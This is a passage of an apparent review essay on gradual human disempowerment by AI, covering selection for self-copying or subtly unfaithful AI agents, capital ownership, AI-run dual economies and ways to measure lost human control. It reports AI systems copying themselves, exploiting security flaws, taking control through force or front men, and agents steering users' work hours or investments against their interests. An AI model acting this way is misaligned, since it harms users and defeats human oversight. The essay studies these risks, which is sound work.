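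This is a good answer to the claim that competition by itself produces selfishness, but it works less well against Ely and Szentes's model. There, people control the electricity and choose which machines to buy, so the machines are largely domesticated. The mutants spread anyway because people can't see the trait that matters. A machine making 1.01 copies instead of one is not noticeable in the way a plane crash is to passengers. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which applies here.

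Boudry and Friederich argue that opacity need not make selection blind, because farmers bred plants and animals successfully for centuries without knowing any genetics. But they add that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise the same problem, arguing that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

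Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. That is plausible for traits that only some breeders want, but a slight tendency to make extra copies helps a system spread under any breeder who doesn't actively select against it.

### Firms that keep everything

The closest thing today to these machines may be a firm that never pays its owners. Suppose two groups of firms each earn 10% a year on their capital. One group pays out half its earnings and grows by 5% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10%. If the second group starts with 1% of all capital, it will own half after about 99 years.

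The comparison is imperfect, because people who receive dividends can invest them in other firms. Dividends are also easy to see, so investors who want an income can avoid a firm that never pays them. It is much harder to tell whether a new data centre will ever help produce something for people. An AI agent running a company could overestimate the value of such projects by 1% and report them all as sound investments. If the company used the same agent to run each new subsidiary, the bias would spread as the company grew.

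*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a similar contest and finds that AI systems that serve people can survive it. The systems in the model belong to families, such as those built from the same weights. Each system either spends all its resources on multiplying or gives up some of them to provide a service to people. Occasionally a failure strikes a whole family at once, and people help restore the systems they think have served them.

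Suppose such failures happen in one round out of ten and serving people takes a fifth of a system's resources. By Lo and Zhao's formula, half the systems in the fastest-growing family serve people if people always recognise which systems served them and the systems can't recover on their own. That share falls to 39% if people judge correctly 90% of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 74% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy, the share falls to zero once families can restore themselves about a third as well as people can. Regular rewards have a stronger effect. At the same accuracy, a reward worth a quarter of what a system normally earns leads every system in the fastest-growing family to serve people.

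Making people richer doesn't encourage AI systems to serve them if those people then help all AI systems equally, because families of systems that contributed nothing benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao also warn that selection may favour some service to people, but too little for them to survive.

Their result is more hopeful than Ely and Szentes's mainly because it assumes that a system either serves people or doesn't, and that people are equally likely to recognise any system that doesn't. But people would find it much harder to recognise a system that served them 99% as well as it should, and small failures like that are what spread in Ely and Szentes's economy.

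### What evidence would show

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that produced selection against useful work. Twenty AI agents received the same arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable agent's.

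One version of the market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another paid the same for right and wrong answers but charged agents for all the text they wrote. Accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that didn't show their working cost less to run. The surviving instructions included "Do not write a single word". Nobody had told the agents how the market paid, so they couldn't have been gaming it deliberately.

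The experiment shows that selection can remove usefulness when buyers don't check for it and preserve it when they do. But Pilgrim and colleagues used a single model and built the copying into the experiment, and the agents didn't trade or produce anything for one another. To show the mechanism at work in the real economy, researchers would have to find AI systems that direct more money or work towards AI than their users would want, pass this tendency on to their successors, and spread faster than equally useful systems because of it.

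Researchers might start with coding agents that customers rate equally but that differ in how often they recommend buying more AI services. If this tendency were spreading by selection, successors of the agents that recommend more would gain customers over several releases. The researchers would also need to rule out other causes. When Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version of their experiment without payments and replaced agents at random, average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That change could have been chance, or rewording the instructions may tend to make them more careful. Rising investment in data centres isn't enough evidence either, because firms expecting more human customers would also build them.

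Copying is probably the least established step at the end of 2026, since companies still choose which models to deploy. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to do so. These experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that the copies can find enough computing power and money to keep multiplying. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a system of AI agents has become capable of evolving, so that they can act before it spreads.

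## Owning: whether property keeps people in command

In Ely and Szentes's economy, people own every firm and all the electricity but earn nothing from them. Many expect instead that, once AI does the work, people will live off their property as landlords do and stay in charge because they own the machines.

### The argument in four steps

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, uses this idea to answer Kulveit and colleagues:

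1. AI does all the useful work, so people no longer earn wages.
2. All income then goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, land and companies.
3. People own the capital.
4. Very capable AI invests it for them, so they don't fall behind by being slow or badly informed.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. After full automation, owners get all 100. If people are the only owners, humanity's share of income is the same as before. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that people will lose influence therefore doesn't follow from the loss of wages unless the money ends up with something other than people.

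AI systems might earn wages and keep them. But according to the notes, anyone can copy a software worker, so competition between the copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. If it didn't, governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. Competition also doesn't obviously favour AI systems that own property, because an owner who wants to keep up with rivals can let an agent trade without supervision and still own everything it earns.

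The third step is true today because the law doesn't let an AI system own anything, though legal personhood for AI would change that. The fourth is the weakest because it assumes that the agents are faithful. According to the notes, the argument fails if AI sabotages its owners, but AI is unlikely to stay slightly unfaithful for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. They would probably either solve it or turn out to be dangerous in a more obvious way. That is a reasonable hope for faults that somebody can measure, but a weaker one for a bias as small as overvaluing data centres by 1%, especially if the AI systems checking for it share the bias.

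### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity to the European aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital, mainly land, and controlled politics. They could have paid for the factories and railways themselves. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, even in countries without a violent revolution.

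One reason is that capital changed form. A factory could earn far more than a field, and its owner could use the profits to build another factory. Someone who began with a small loan and one mill could therefore become richer than a duke. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps including some nobody can predict.

In theory, the aristocrats could have bought a small piece of every new business, but much of the growth came from firms too new for investors to have heard of, and some needed little outside money. Investors have the same trouble today. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that an American can't hold Elon Musk's company xAI directly in a workplace retirement account, while the sultan of Oman can invest in it.

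Landlords also didn't know what their land was worth to an industrialist. Suppose a field yields £100 a year beyond what the farmer needs to live on. The landlord knows this from long experience and charges nearly £100 in rent. A factory on the same field would earn £1,000, but the landlord knows nothing about factories and asks for £300. The industrialist keeps £700 and invests it. AI agents that used people's capital might likewise know much better than the owners what it could earn, and could build up wealth by paying them less than that.

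Readers of the LessWrong version of *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* disputed its historical example of European nobles. One objected that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that kept their titles and estates, whereas nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century. Nobody gave figures for what happened to a typical noble family, so the example is at most suggestive.

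A better reply in the same discussion is that faithful AI agents would work for their owners, whereas the men who ran the new factories worked for themselves. With such agents, aristocrats who held 90% of the capital would in effect have had 90% of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The people who spotted the new opportunities would then have been working for the aristocrats, and little of the value would have gone to others.

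Millidge accepts much of this. He thinks people can safely use agents that strictly follow human instructions, and he sees little commercial reason to build agents that pursue long-term goals of their own. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that an employee who can work towards a distant goal is worth more than one who can't. Both may be right, since an agent can plan ten years ahead in pursuit of someone else's goal. But its owner will find it harder to tell whether a ten-year plan follows their instructions than whether a purchase made today does.

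### How fast a share can shrink

According to Millidge, people can't keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all the value it creates, because even a 1% leak compounds. That is true in the very long run, but how fast their share falls depends on the size of the leak. Suppose all wealth earns 5% a year, and AI systems keep and reinvest 1% of the gains on people's wealth. People's share then takes nearly 1,400 years to fall by half. If the AI systems keep 50% of the gains, it takes 28 years. Millidge thinks established owners have probably captured less than half of the value in past periods of rapid change.

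AI-controlled wealth could also simply grow faster than people's. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and theirs grows by 5% a year, while the other 1% grows by 10%. With continuous growth, the two are equal when

e^(0.05t) = 99, so t = ln 99 / 0.05,

or about 92 years. (Adding growth once a year, as in the earlier example of firms that reinvest everything, makes it 99 years.) By then, people's wealth has grown about 99-fold. After another 92 years they own only 1% of the total, but are about 9,800 times as rich as at the start.

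The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. In the table, people's wealth always grows by 5% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI-controlled wealth | Years until shares are equal | Growth of people's wealth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | |
| 7% | 230 | 98,000-fold |
| 10% | 92 | 99-fold |
| 15% | 46 | 10-fold |
| 30% | 18 | 2.5-fold |

If the gap were small, physical limits would probably stop growth long before the shares were equal. If it were large, people could lose half their share within a generation and gain much less in return. Land would also remain scarce, however rich people became.

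The gap in the example would arise even if AI agents and people both earned 10%, as long as people spent half of their returns. Spending may be the hardest cause to remove, since it is what people want the money for. AI agents might also earn higher returns, for instance by investing in new firms that are closed to ordinary savers. That advantage would shrink if people could hire the same agents and buy the same shares. A tax that took half of the returns on AI-controlled wealth would close the gap in the example.

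AI systems would also need a way to get the first 1%. A standing instruction to maximise the value of an account would be enough to give an AI system control of some wealth, even if it couldn't legally own any. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a broader route while trying to make the best case for the view it disputes. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and companies and users gain an advantage from agents that are not entirely faithful. People start to think it is fine for an AI to spend some resources on its own projects, and they prefer assistants that play down the long-term cost. Careful owners keep their money for a while, but they are a shrinking minority.

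Each person may benefit from this arrangement even as people as a whole lose power. One of Millidge's readers similarly argued that the aristocrats never acted together to stop industrialization, partly because many of them profited from it.

### A human economy beside an AI economy

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems accumulated capital alongside people. In its model, production needs physical capital, including computers and robots, and instructions for operating it, which people or AI can provide.

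Suppose each robot needs one hour of instructions a day. If there are 100 robots and people can supply only 50 hours, instructions are scarce and people can charge a lot for them. If AI can supply a million hours, instructions become almost worthless and nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the robots. In the long run, human labour and AI software both earn a share of income close to zero. This supports the ownership argument as long as people own the robots.

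In what Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy, AI systems keep the earnings from their services and buy robots. Companies might allow this because it helps them win customers and make more profit, or the AI systems might take control by force or work through human front men. Both sides then accumulate capital, and the AI systems respect people's property, but the human economy grows so much more slowly that its share of the total falls towards zero. Inequality among people may even decline, because the fast growth is in the AI economy.

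The human share vanishes in this scenario because people run their machines with human thought, perhaps with some help from AI tools, while the other side has much better AI. If people could use equally good AI on their own capital and saved as much as the other side, their share would stay the same even after human work disappeared. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving and market structure out of their model, so it can't show how fast the share would fall. The model also implies that AI systems would have to buy most of their first robots early, while their services still sold for a good price.

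The dual economy might not last either. Its two sides would compete for energy, land and minerals, and Growiec and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable AI could then stop respecting people's property rights. People would then have only the income the AI chose to give them, which could be nothing.

### Income, control, knowledge and enforcement

Ownership can combine an income, the right to direct how the property is used, the knowledge needed to direct it well, and the power to enforce the claim. A woman who lets out a flat has all four. She gets the rent, can decide to replace the kitchen, knows that the roof leaks, and can go to court if the tenant stops paying. Someone who owns shares may have only some of these.

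Anthropic's share structure separates financial ownership from control unusually clearly. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes an offering that gives buyers a financial stake but almost no say. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no economic rights. A trust elects most of the board through another class of stock, which also has no economic rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

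The founders can keep control without keeping much of the income. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and according to Lichtenberg they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling share. That share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely and thinks they and the employees together could overrule the trust.

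People hold all of this control, so Anthropic is not an example of AI taking over a company. The company says the trust should help it balance investors' interests with those of everyone it affects, which public shareholders might not do if they were in charge. Still, the example shows that investors will give up control if they expect a good return. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies with several classes have also outperformed similar shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Perhaps only founders of very promising companies can insist on such terms, but investors have had little financial reason to refuse them.

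Even shareholders with full voting rights often lack the knowledge to use them. Millidge points out that managers know their company far better than investors do, especially those who own a small part of everything. He expects this gap to be much wider if AI systems run companies in industries that people barely understand. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a shareholder could ask another AI to explain what the managers are doing. That would help if the adviser was truthful and didn't share the managers' blind spots, but the shareholder would still need enough votes to act on the advice.

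Everything else depends on enforcement. A share is an entry in a register, valuable because a court will order the company to honour it and officials will carry out the order. One of Millidge's readers asked why very powerful AI would respect human property. Today, a company that refused to pay its shareholders would face human judges and police. If AI systems did those jobs too, property would protect people only as long as the systems obeyed the law.

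When agents make the decisions, income is therefore the part of ownership most likely to survive. People can collect it without voting or understanding the business, as savers in index funds already do. Owners may keep the legal right to direct what they own, but that right means little if they don't know enough to use it. Ownership may therefore keep people rich, but it isn't enough to keep them in command. If property rights aren't enforced, owners lose the income too.

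### Which people own the capital

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and that economic power would become very concentrated. Suppose a nurse earns £35,000 a year from her job and £2,000 from her savings, while a rich investor earns £1 million from his shares. Automation then ends her job and triples the return on capital. Her income falls from £37,000 to £6,000, while his rises to £3 million. Their combined income has nearly tripled, and people still own everything.

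Growiec and colleagues use the Gini coefficient to describe current inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Wages keep incomes more equal than wealth because each person has only one brain and cannot inherit more. If wages disappeared and governments did not intervene, income would become about as unequal as the ownership of capital.

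Poor countries could also find it harder to catch up with rich ones. Trammell explains that they have caught up mainly by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive, and that full automation would remove that route. He also thinks fortunes might last much longer if AI made the world more stable or let people control what their descendants did with an inheritance. He thinks that unless the rich became unusually generous, essentially only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

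The notes use this concentration to argue that humanity as a whole would stay in command. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would know if they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. The notes guess that people are about ten times less likely to lose all power to faithful AI than to suffer either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI. For most people, though, rule by a few dozen owners would be little better than economy D with its single owner.

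### States that can do without workers

People without much capital would depend on governments to share the income from it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explains why governments might stop. European elites gave workers the vote and a share of the wealth in the 19th and 20th centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped production. They also needed healthy workers who could read. If machines did the work, strikes would no longer stop production, and elites would have no financial reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income.

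AI could also make protest less effective. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology helped suppress it.

Governments would also collect less income tax just as more people needed support. They would have to rely on taxing AI companies, which could demand influence over how the money was spent. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells the cars and pays tax on its profits, on wages and on what it buys. If the factory instead made household robots that grew the family's food and made its clothes, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

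In practice, the robots would still need chips and metals from elsewhere, and a government could tax the factory or the land. Carvalho presents the scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He thinks the closest precedent is colonialism, under which many indigenous societies lost their land and the customs that held them together, and then struggled to join the new economy or keep the old one going.

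Oil states are a more familiar comparison. A government that lives on oil money needs little from its taxpayers, and many such governments have neglected or repressed them. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes the blog No Set Gauge, whose best case for an automated world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. In that scenario, everyone lives well, but people without a lot of capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

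However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work. Even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers, doctors and clerks, which gives them some power they would lose if AI could do those jobs. Capital is also easier to move abroad than an oil field, so even a government that wanted to share the wealth could find capital hard to tax. But a small group can seize an oil field more easily than shares owned by millions of pension savers, at least while the courts protect those savers.

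### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that writers on gradual decline, including Kulveit and colleagues, treat people as onlookers. In their accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and hardly anyone organises to stop them. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier protesters.

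People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their place in the economy may revolt long before they lose it. Jedlička calls this kind of break in social life a "social singularity" when the expectation of very powerful AI causes it. The results would differ between countries. The European Union's worker protections might soften the shock, for example, while China's government could slow AI down if it saw a threat to its own control.

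These are good reasons to doubt that people everywhere would lose power without resisting, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and he expects workers and companies that depend on AI to form a powerful bloc to defend it.

Timing may matter most. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* favours leaving much of the work on this problem until later, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have better AI to help them. But ordinary people may have less power by then. A strike by hospital staff forces the government to negotiate today because wards close without them, but the government can ignore a strike once machines can run the wards.

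## Measuring whether outcomes still follow human interests

People can use their bargaining power to protect their place in the economy only if they notice in time that they are losing it. The best-known economic statistics give poor warning because they measure how much an economy produces and earns, which could keep rising for years after the economy stopped serving most people.

### Output, profits and asset prices

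*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) quotes Simon Kuznets's 1934 warning that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred" from a figure like GDP. In economy A, for example, GDP rises tenfold while human consumption only doubles. GDP can even fall while people become better off, if a free product replaces one they used to pay for. When WhatsApp replaced paid text messages, GDP reflected the phone companies' lost sales but not the benefit of the free messages.

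Profits can rise because people are losing out. If machines replaced all the workers without producing anything extra, owners would gain exactly what workers lost. If investors expected this to last, share prices would also rise, even though output had not grown and most people had lost their income. Land prices may rise because data centres are outbidding families.

### What people consume and how they feel

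Human consumption per head is a better starting measure because it leaves out what machines buy for one another. The average can still mislead. In economy D it is 14, although nine out of ten people consume 1, so statisticians would also need to report what the typical person and the poorest tenth consume.

Even a complete record of who consumed what would miss some of the harm that agents can do. Ana's agent overvalued bread and bought her a basket that cost the same at market prices as the one she would have chosen. Consumption statistics would therefore show no loss, although she was worse off.

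Human final demand as a share of output would give an early warning about economy A, where it falls from 70% to 14%. But the share would also fall if people were saving heavily for a richer future. As the earlier comparison of investment rules showed, the figures for the first few years can look almost the same whether or not the owners will ever be paid. The share is therefore most useful alongside information about who directs the rest of the economy and whether they have promised to pay anything out.

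The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016) combine average consumption, inequality, leisure and life expectancy in a measure called consumption-equivalent welfare. They imagine someone who doesn't know which member of a society they will be, and ask what level of consumption in a reference country would be as attractive to that person as living in the society. If each person's benefit is the logarithm of what they consume, and everything else is equal, economy D is only as attractive as one in which everybody consumes 1.6, the tenth root of 131. This is a much better measure of welfare in D than its average consumption of 14. However, the measure counts time off work as a gain even if nobody wanted it, so mass unemployment with generous state benefits would score very well. Economy C would also score very well, because people's lack of say doesn't lower the score.

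GDP-B adds the value of free goods to GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that value in experiments where people decided how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month, and their decisions could have real consequences. They found that counting Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in American welfare from 2004 to 2017. Counting smartphone improvements adds about 0.63 points, though that estimate relies on how people in a Dutch university laboratory valued phone cameras.

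Such an adjustment may matter even more for AI agents, because many people use them without paying. But people may demand a lot of money to give something up merely because they depend on it. Users of Parfit's joyless but addictive drug would demand a large sum to go without it for a month, and GDP-B would count that sum as welfare. Similarly, an agent that let its user forget how to manage a household budget would appear more valuable every year.

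Wellbeing surveys avoid this problem because they don't rely on prices or choices. They could detect Leila's discomfort with her new headphones, or the loneliness of someone with a high income and nothing to do. But they would not reveal a problem in economy B, where agents have shaped people's wants to be easy to satisfy. People also can't report a loss they don't know about, such as the worse prices that weaker agents got in Anthropic's office market.

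### When the agent makes the choice

A deeper problem with all measures that rely on choices is that an agent's choices reveal its own objective, which may not be what its user wants. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) work out how this affects the standard problem of judging an income tax.

Someone who sets her own hours works until the benefit of working a little more would only equal the extra effort. If a slightly higher tax then leads her to work slightly less, the lost pay and the extra rest cancel out. An economist can therefore ignore how the change in hours affects her welfare, and count only the tax she pays and the change in government revenue.

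That reasoning fails if an AI agent picks her shifts and gets them wrong. Zhang and colleagues measure the error with what they call the marginal execution wedge:

ξ = u′(c) × (1 − t) − v′(h) / θ

Here c is what the worker consumes, t is the tax rate on extra income, h is how much she works, and θ is what she earns per unit of work. The first term is how much she benefits from one more unit of income after tax, where u′(c) is the value to her of a little more consumption. The second is how much she minds the extra work needed to earn it. The wedge is zero if she works as much as she wants to, negative if she works more than that, and positive if she works less.

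Suppose two delivery drivers pay 25% tax and both have a utility of ln(c) − h²/2, where c is take-home pay in thousands of pounds a year and h is work in units of a 40-hour week. Maria has a productivity of 20, so she would earn £20,000 a year for a 40-hour week, but her agent has her work 48 hours (h = 1.2). Tom has a productivity of 30, and his agent has him work 32 hours (h = 0.8). Both therefore earn £24,000 and keep £18,000.

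| | Benefit of earning £1,000 more | Cost of the effort | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.75/18 = 0.042 | 1.2/20 = 0.060 | −0.018 |
| Tom | 0.75/18 = 0.042 | 0.8/30 = 0.027 | +0.015 |

Maria and Tom would each work 40 hours if they chose for themselves. Maria is overworked and Tom is underworked, and each loses about as much as they would from a 4% cut in consumption. A tax office that sees only their incomes can't tell them apart. If a higher tax led both agents to cut earnings slightly, the drop in hours would help Maria and hurt Tom.

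Zhang and colleagues call income like this welfare-opaque. They prove that two economies can have the same income distribution and the same response to taxes, even though a tax change affects people's welfare differently in each. This can happen even when the workers in both economies have the same preferences and abilities, and only the agents' hidden rules differ.

Whether a fall in hours is a benefit also depends on whose hours change, so the average wedge isn't enough to judge it. With equal numbers of Marias and Toms, the average is about −0.002. Weighted by response, the average is −0.007 if the Marias' agents respond twice as strongly to the tax, which makes the fall in hours a benefit on balance, and +0.004 if the Toms' agents do, which makes it a cost.

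Even without AI agents, income is imperfect evidence of what workers want, because many employers dictate hours and people misjudge their own interests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that economists already study such errors. But with AI agents, another party controls the rule that turns a worker's preferences into working hours. A software update could presumably change that rule for millions of workers overnight.

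### Five models choose a worker's hours

Zhang and colleagues also used 4,500 runs to test how five AI models choose working hours. In each run, they described an invented worker to a model and offered it 27 working weeks, from 5 to 70 hours. For each option, they listed the worker's after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and a score combining the three. They varied the worker's wage and the tax rate.

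When told to act as the worker's assistant and choose the highest score, the models chose it in all 450 runs. In other runs, the instructions added a platform's interest in getting more work completed. The table covers these other runs, 720 for each model.

| Model | Best score | Too many hours | Too few hours | Average error, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 711 | 9 | 0 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 684 | 21 | 15 | −0.07 |
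| GLM | 635 | 20 | 65 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 513 | 196 | 11 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 496 | 132 | 92 | +0.15 |

Qwen's average error was only nine minutes a week because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. It added an average of 6.8 hours when it chose too many and removed 8.5 when it chose too few. GPT-mini and Qwen mostly added hours for the two lowest-paid workers, while GLM mostly cut the hours of the highest-paid. So a regulator who knew only that a platform had a conflict of interest couldn't predict which workers it would harm, or even whether they would work too much or too little.

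The perfect result under faithful instructions offers limited reassurance, because the models only had to find the highest number in a table. In a smaller follow-up, they picked the best option in all 89 usable answers when they saw the scores, but in only 26 of 90 when they had to calculate the scores from a formula. An agent advising real workers would have neither the scores nor a formula. The experiment also recorded recommendations for imaginary people, so it doesn't show how many real workers would accept an extra shift because an agent suggested it.

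### Asking people to choose again

A more direct test is to let people make some of the choices themselves and compare the results. A shopping service could take a random 1% of its agents' purchases, show each customer the same options without revealing the agent's pick, and ask her to choose. Suppose customers pick something different from the agent 30% of the time. Some of that would be ordinary inconsistency, so researchers would also need to measure how often people choose differently when they make the same choice twice without an agent. If they do so 20% of the time, the agent accounts for roughly the other ten percentage points.

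The number of times people disagree with an agent's choice matters less than how much they would give up to change it. The mistake is trivial if a customer would pay only 10p to swap the agent's kettle for her own choice, but not if a driver would give up £50 a week to get her evenings back. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking workers how many hours they would like to work, which would quickly distinguish Maria from Tom.

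This test works best for things that people understand well. A saver who disagrees with her agent about bonds may be wrong. For decisions like hers, a more informative test would be to offer the agent to a random half of a large group and compare how the two halves fare over several years. Neither test is conclusive if the agents have already shaped what people want, since people may then choose what the agents would have chosen for them.

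Auditors could examine many more decisions than people could redo themselves. To see why an agent assigned a shift, an auditor would need to know which shifts were available, which version of the model was running, what objectives the company had given it, what it recommended, and whether the worker overrode it. Zhang and colleagues think a few well-chosen statistics, such as how recommendations change with a worker's fatigue or with messages from the platform, can be more useful than a long technical report. But records of what an agent did don't show what its user wanted, so auditors would also need to survey users.

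Records of human approval need checking too. An online note, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests sending human overseers decisions they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. A pension fund could include ten deliberately flawed proposals among the two hundred its board considers each year, and withdraw them before anyone traded on them. If the board approved nine of the ten, its approval of the other proposals would be very weak evidence that they were sound. One reader pointed out that such tests mostly catch the failures testers expect. They can also miss organisations where people notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability.

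The note suggests two other signs that people have lost control: they say so, or they can no longer predict what a system will do. It contrasts an artist who can carry out a particular vision with someone who types requests into an image generator and picks the best result. Similarly, a business owner who can predict which suppliers her agent will reject has more control than one who finds out afterwards.

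Researchers could run most of these tests on a single company now, but not yet on the world economy. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) looked for evidence that economic activity was shifting to AI agents, but found no comparable global data on delegated tasks, the completeness of audit records or human overrides. It had to use indirect signs, such as investment in AI and the electricity that data centres consume.

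### Does production still follow demand?

Even if every agent bought what its user wanted, producers might stop responding to demand. Researchers could check whether production changes when there is a sudden change in what people want or can afford, such as when a heat wave makes people want fans or a health scare puts them off a food. A government could also give extra money to households in randomly chosen towns, and economists could track what shops stock and builders build there.

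Suppose an extra £1 million of household spending leads firms to supply £800,000 more goods and services within a year, with the rest lost to higher prices. If the same increase in spending produced only £300,000 more six years later, firms would have become much less responsive to people. A general shortage of steel or electricity might be the cause, so researchers should also measure how supply responds when data centres spend an extra £1 million. If suppliers expanded quickly for data centres but not for households, a weaker link between production and human demand would be the more likely explanation.

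This test measures how well firms respond to human customers, but not how much of the economy depends on those customers. In economy A, firms might respond perfectly to human customers even though they account for only 14% of output. The test also doesn't cover people with no money, unless they are among those who receive the payments.

Measures of control could cover the rest of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They would also report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. But they admit that many social systems have no outside reference point for measuring alignment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that figures on AI use don't distinguish between uses that give people more power and uses that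 give them less. If a company's programmers let AI write all the code, the company may have lost control of its software, or the programmers may now be able to build what they want.

It may be more useful to count the decisions that people can still reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but does not specify how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest. It treats a loss of influence as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to get it back. Reversibility is therefore worth measuring separately from the number of decisions that AI makes.

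Organisations would have to try using their legal powers, because counting them would not be enough. A bank could switch off its AI credit system for a week to see whether its staff could still decide on loans, then report what the exercise cost and how long it took to recover. The number of times people override their agents would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the agents are excellent or that nobody is checking them.

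### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

Some researchers want to combine such measures in a Gradual Disempowerment Index. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the project aims to turn the dispute about whether people will lose control into concrete questions that experts and professional forecasters can bet on or assign probabilities to. At the time, he said, anyone who disagreed had to write a paper or go on a podcast.

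Duvenaud acknowledged that such measures are hard to interpret. He suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, among other things, since a sharp fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting each other. But it might also mean that medicine had improved, or that people had found better relationships in virtual reality. He concluded that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". He also compared people to a turkey that takes its daily meals as evidence that the farmer is on its side, when the farmer is fattening it for slaughter.

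The turkey comparison is a good reason not to rely on living standards, but taken too far it would make any reassuring evidence worthless. A turkey that could look at the farm's accounts, or try to leave, would learn more about its situation than it does from being fed well. This is a reason to include tests of control in the index, such as planted errors and attempts to reverse decisions, because they can reveal a loss of control while people are still comfortable.

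Forecasts could also help before anyone agrees on a definition. Two economists who disagree about whether people are losing influence could still each estimate how much money AI systems will spend without human approval in 2030. If one estimate turned out to be badly wrong, that would show whose picture of the economy was more accurate, though it wouldn't settle the larger question.

### *Who's in Charge?*

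*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of whether AI use reduces people's control. It analysed conversations rather than purchases, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two, including Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go.

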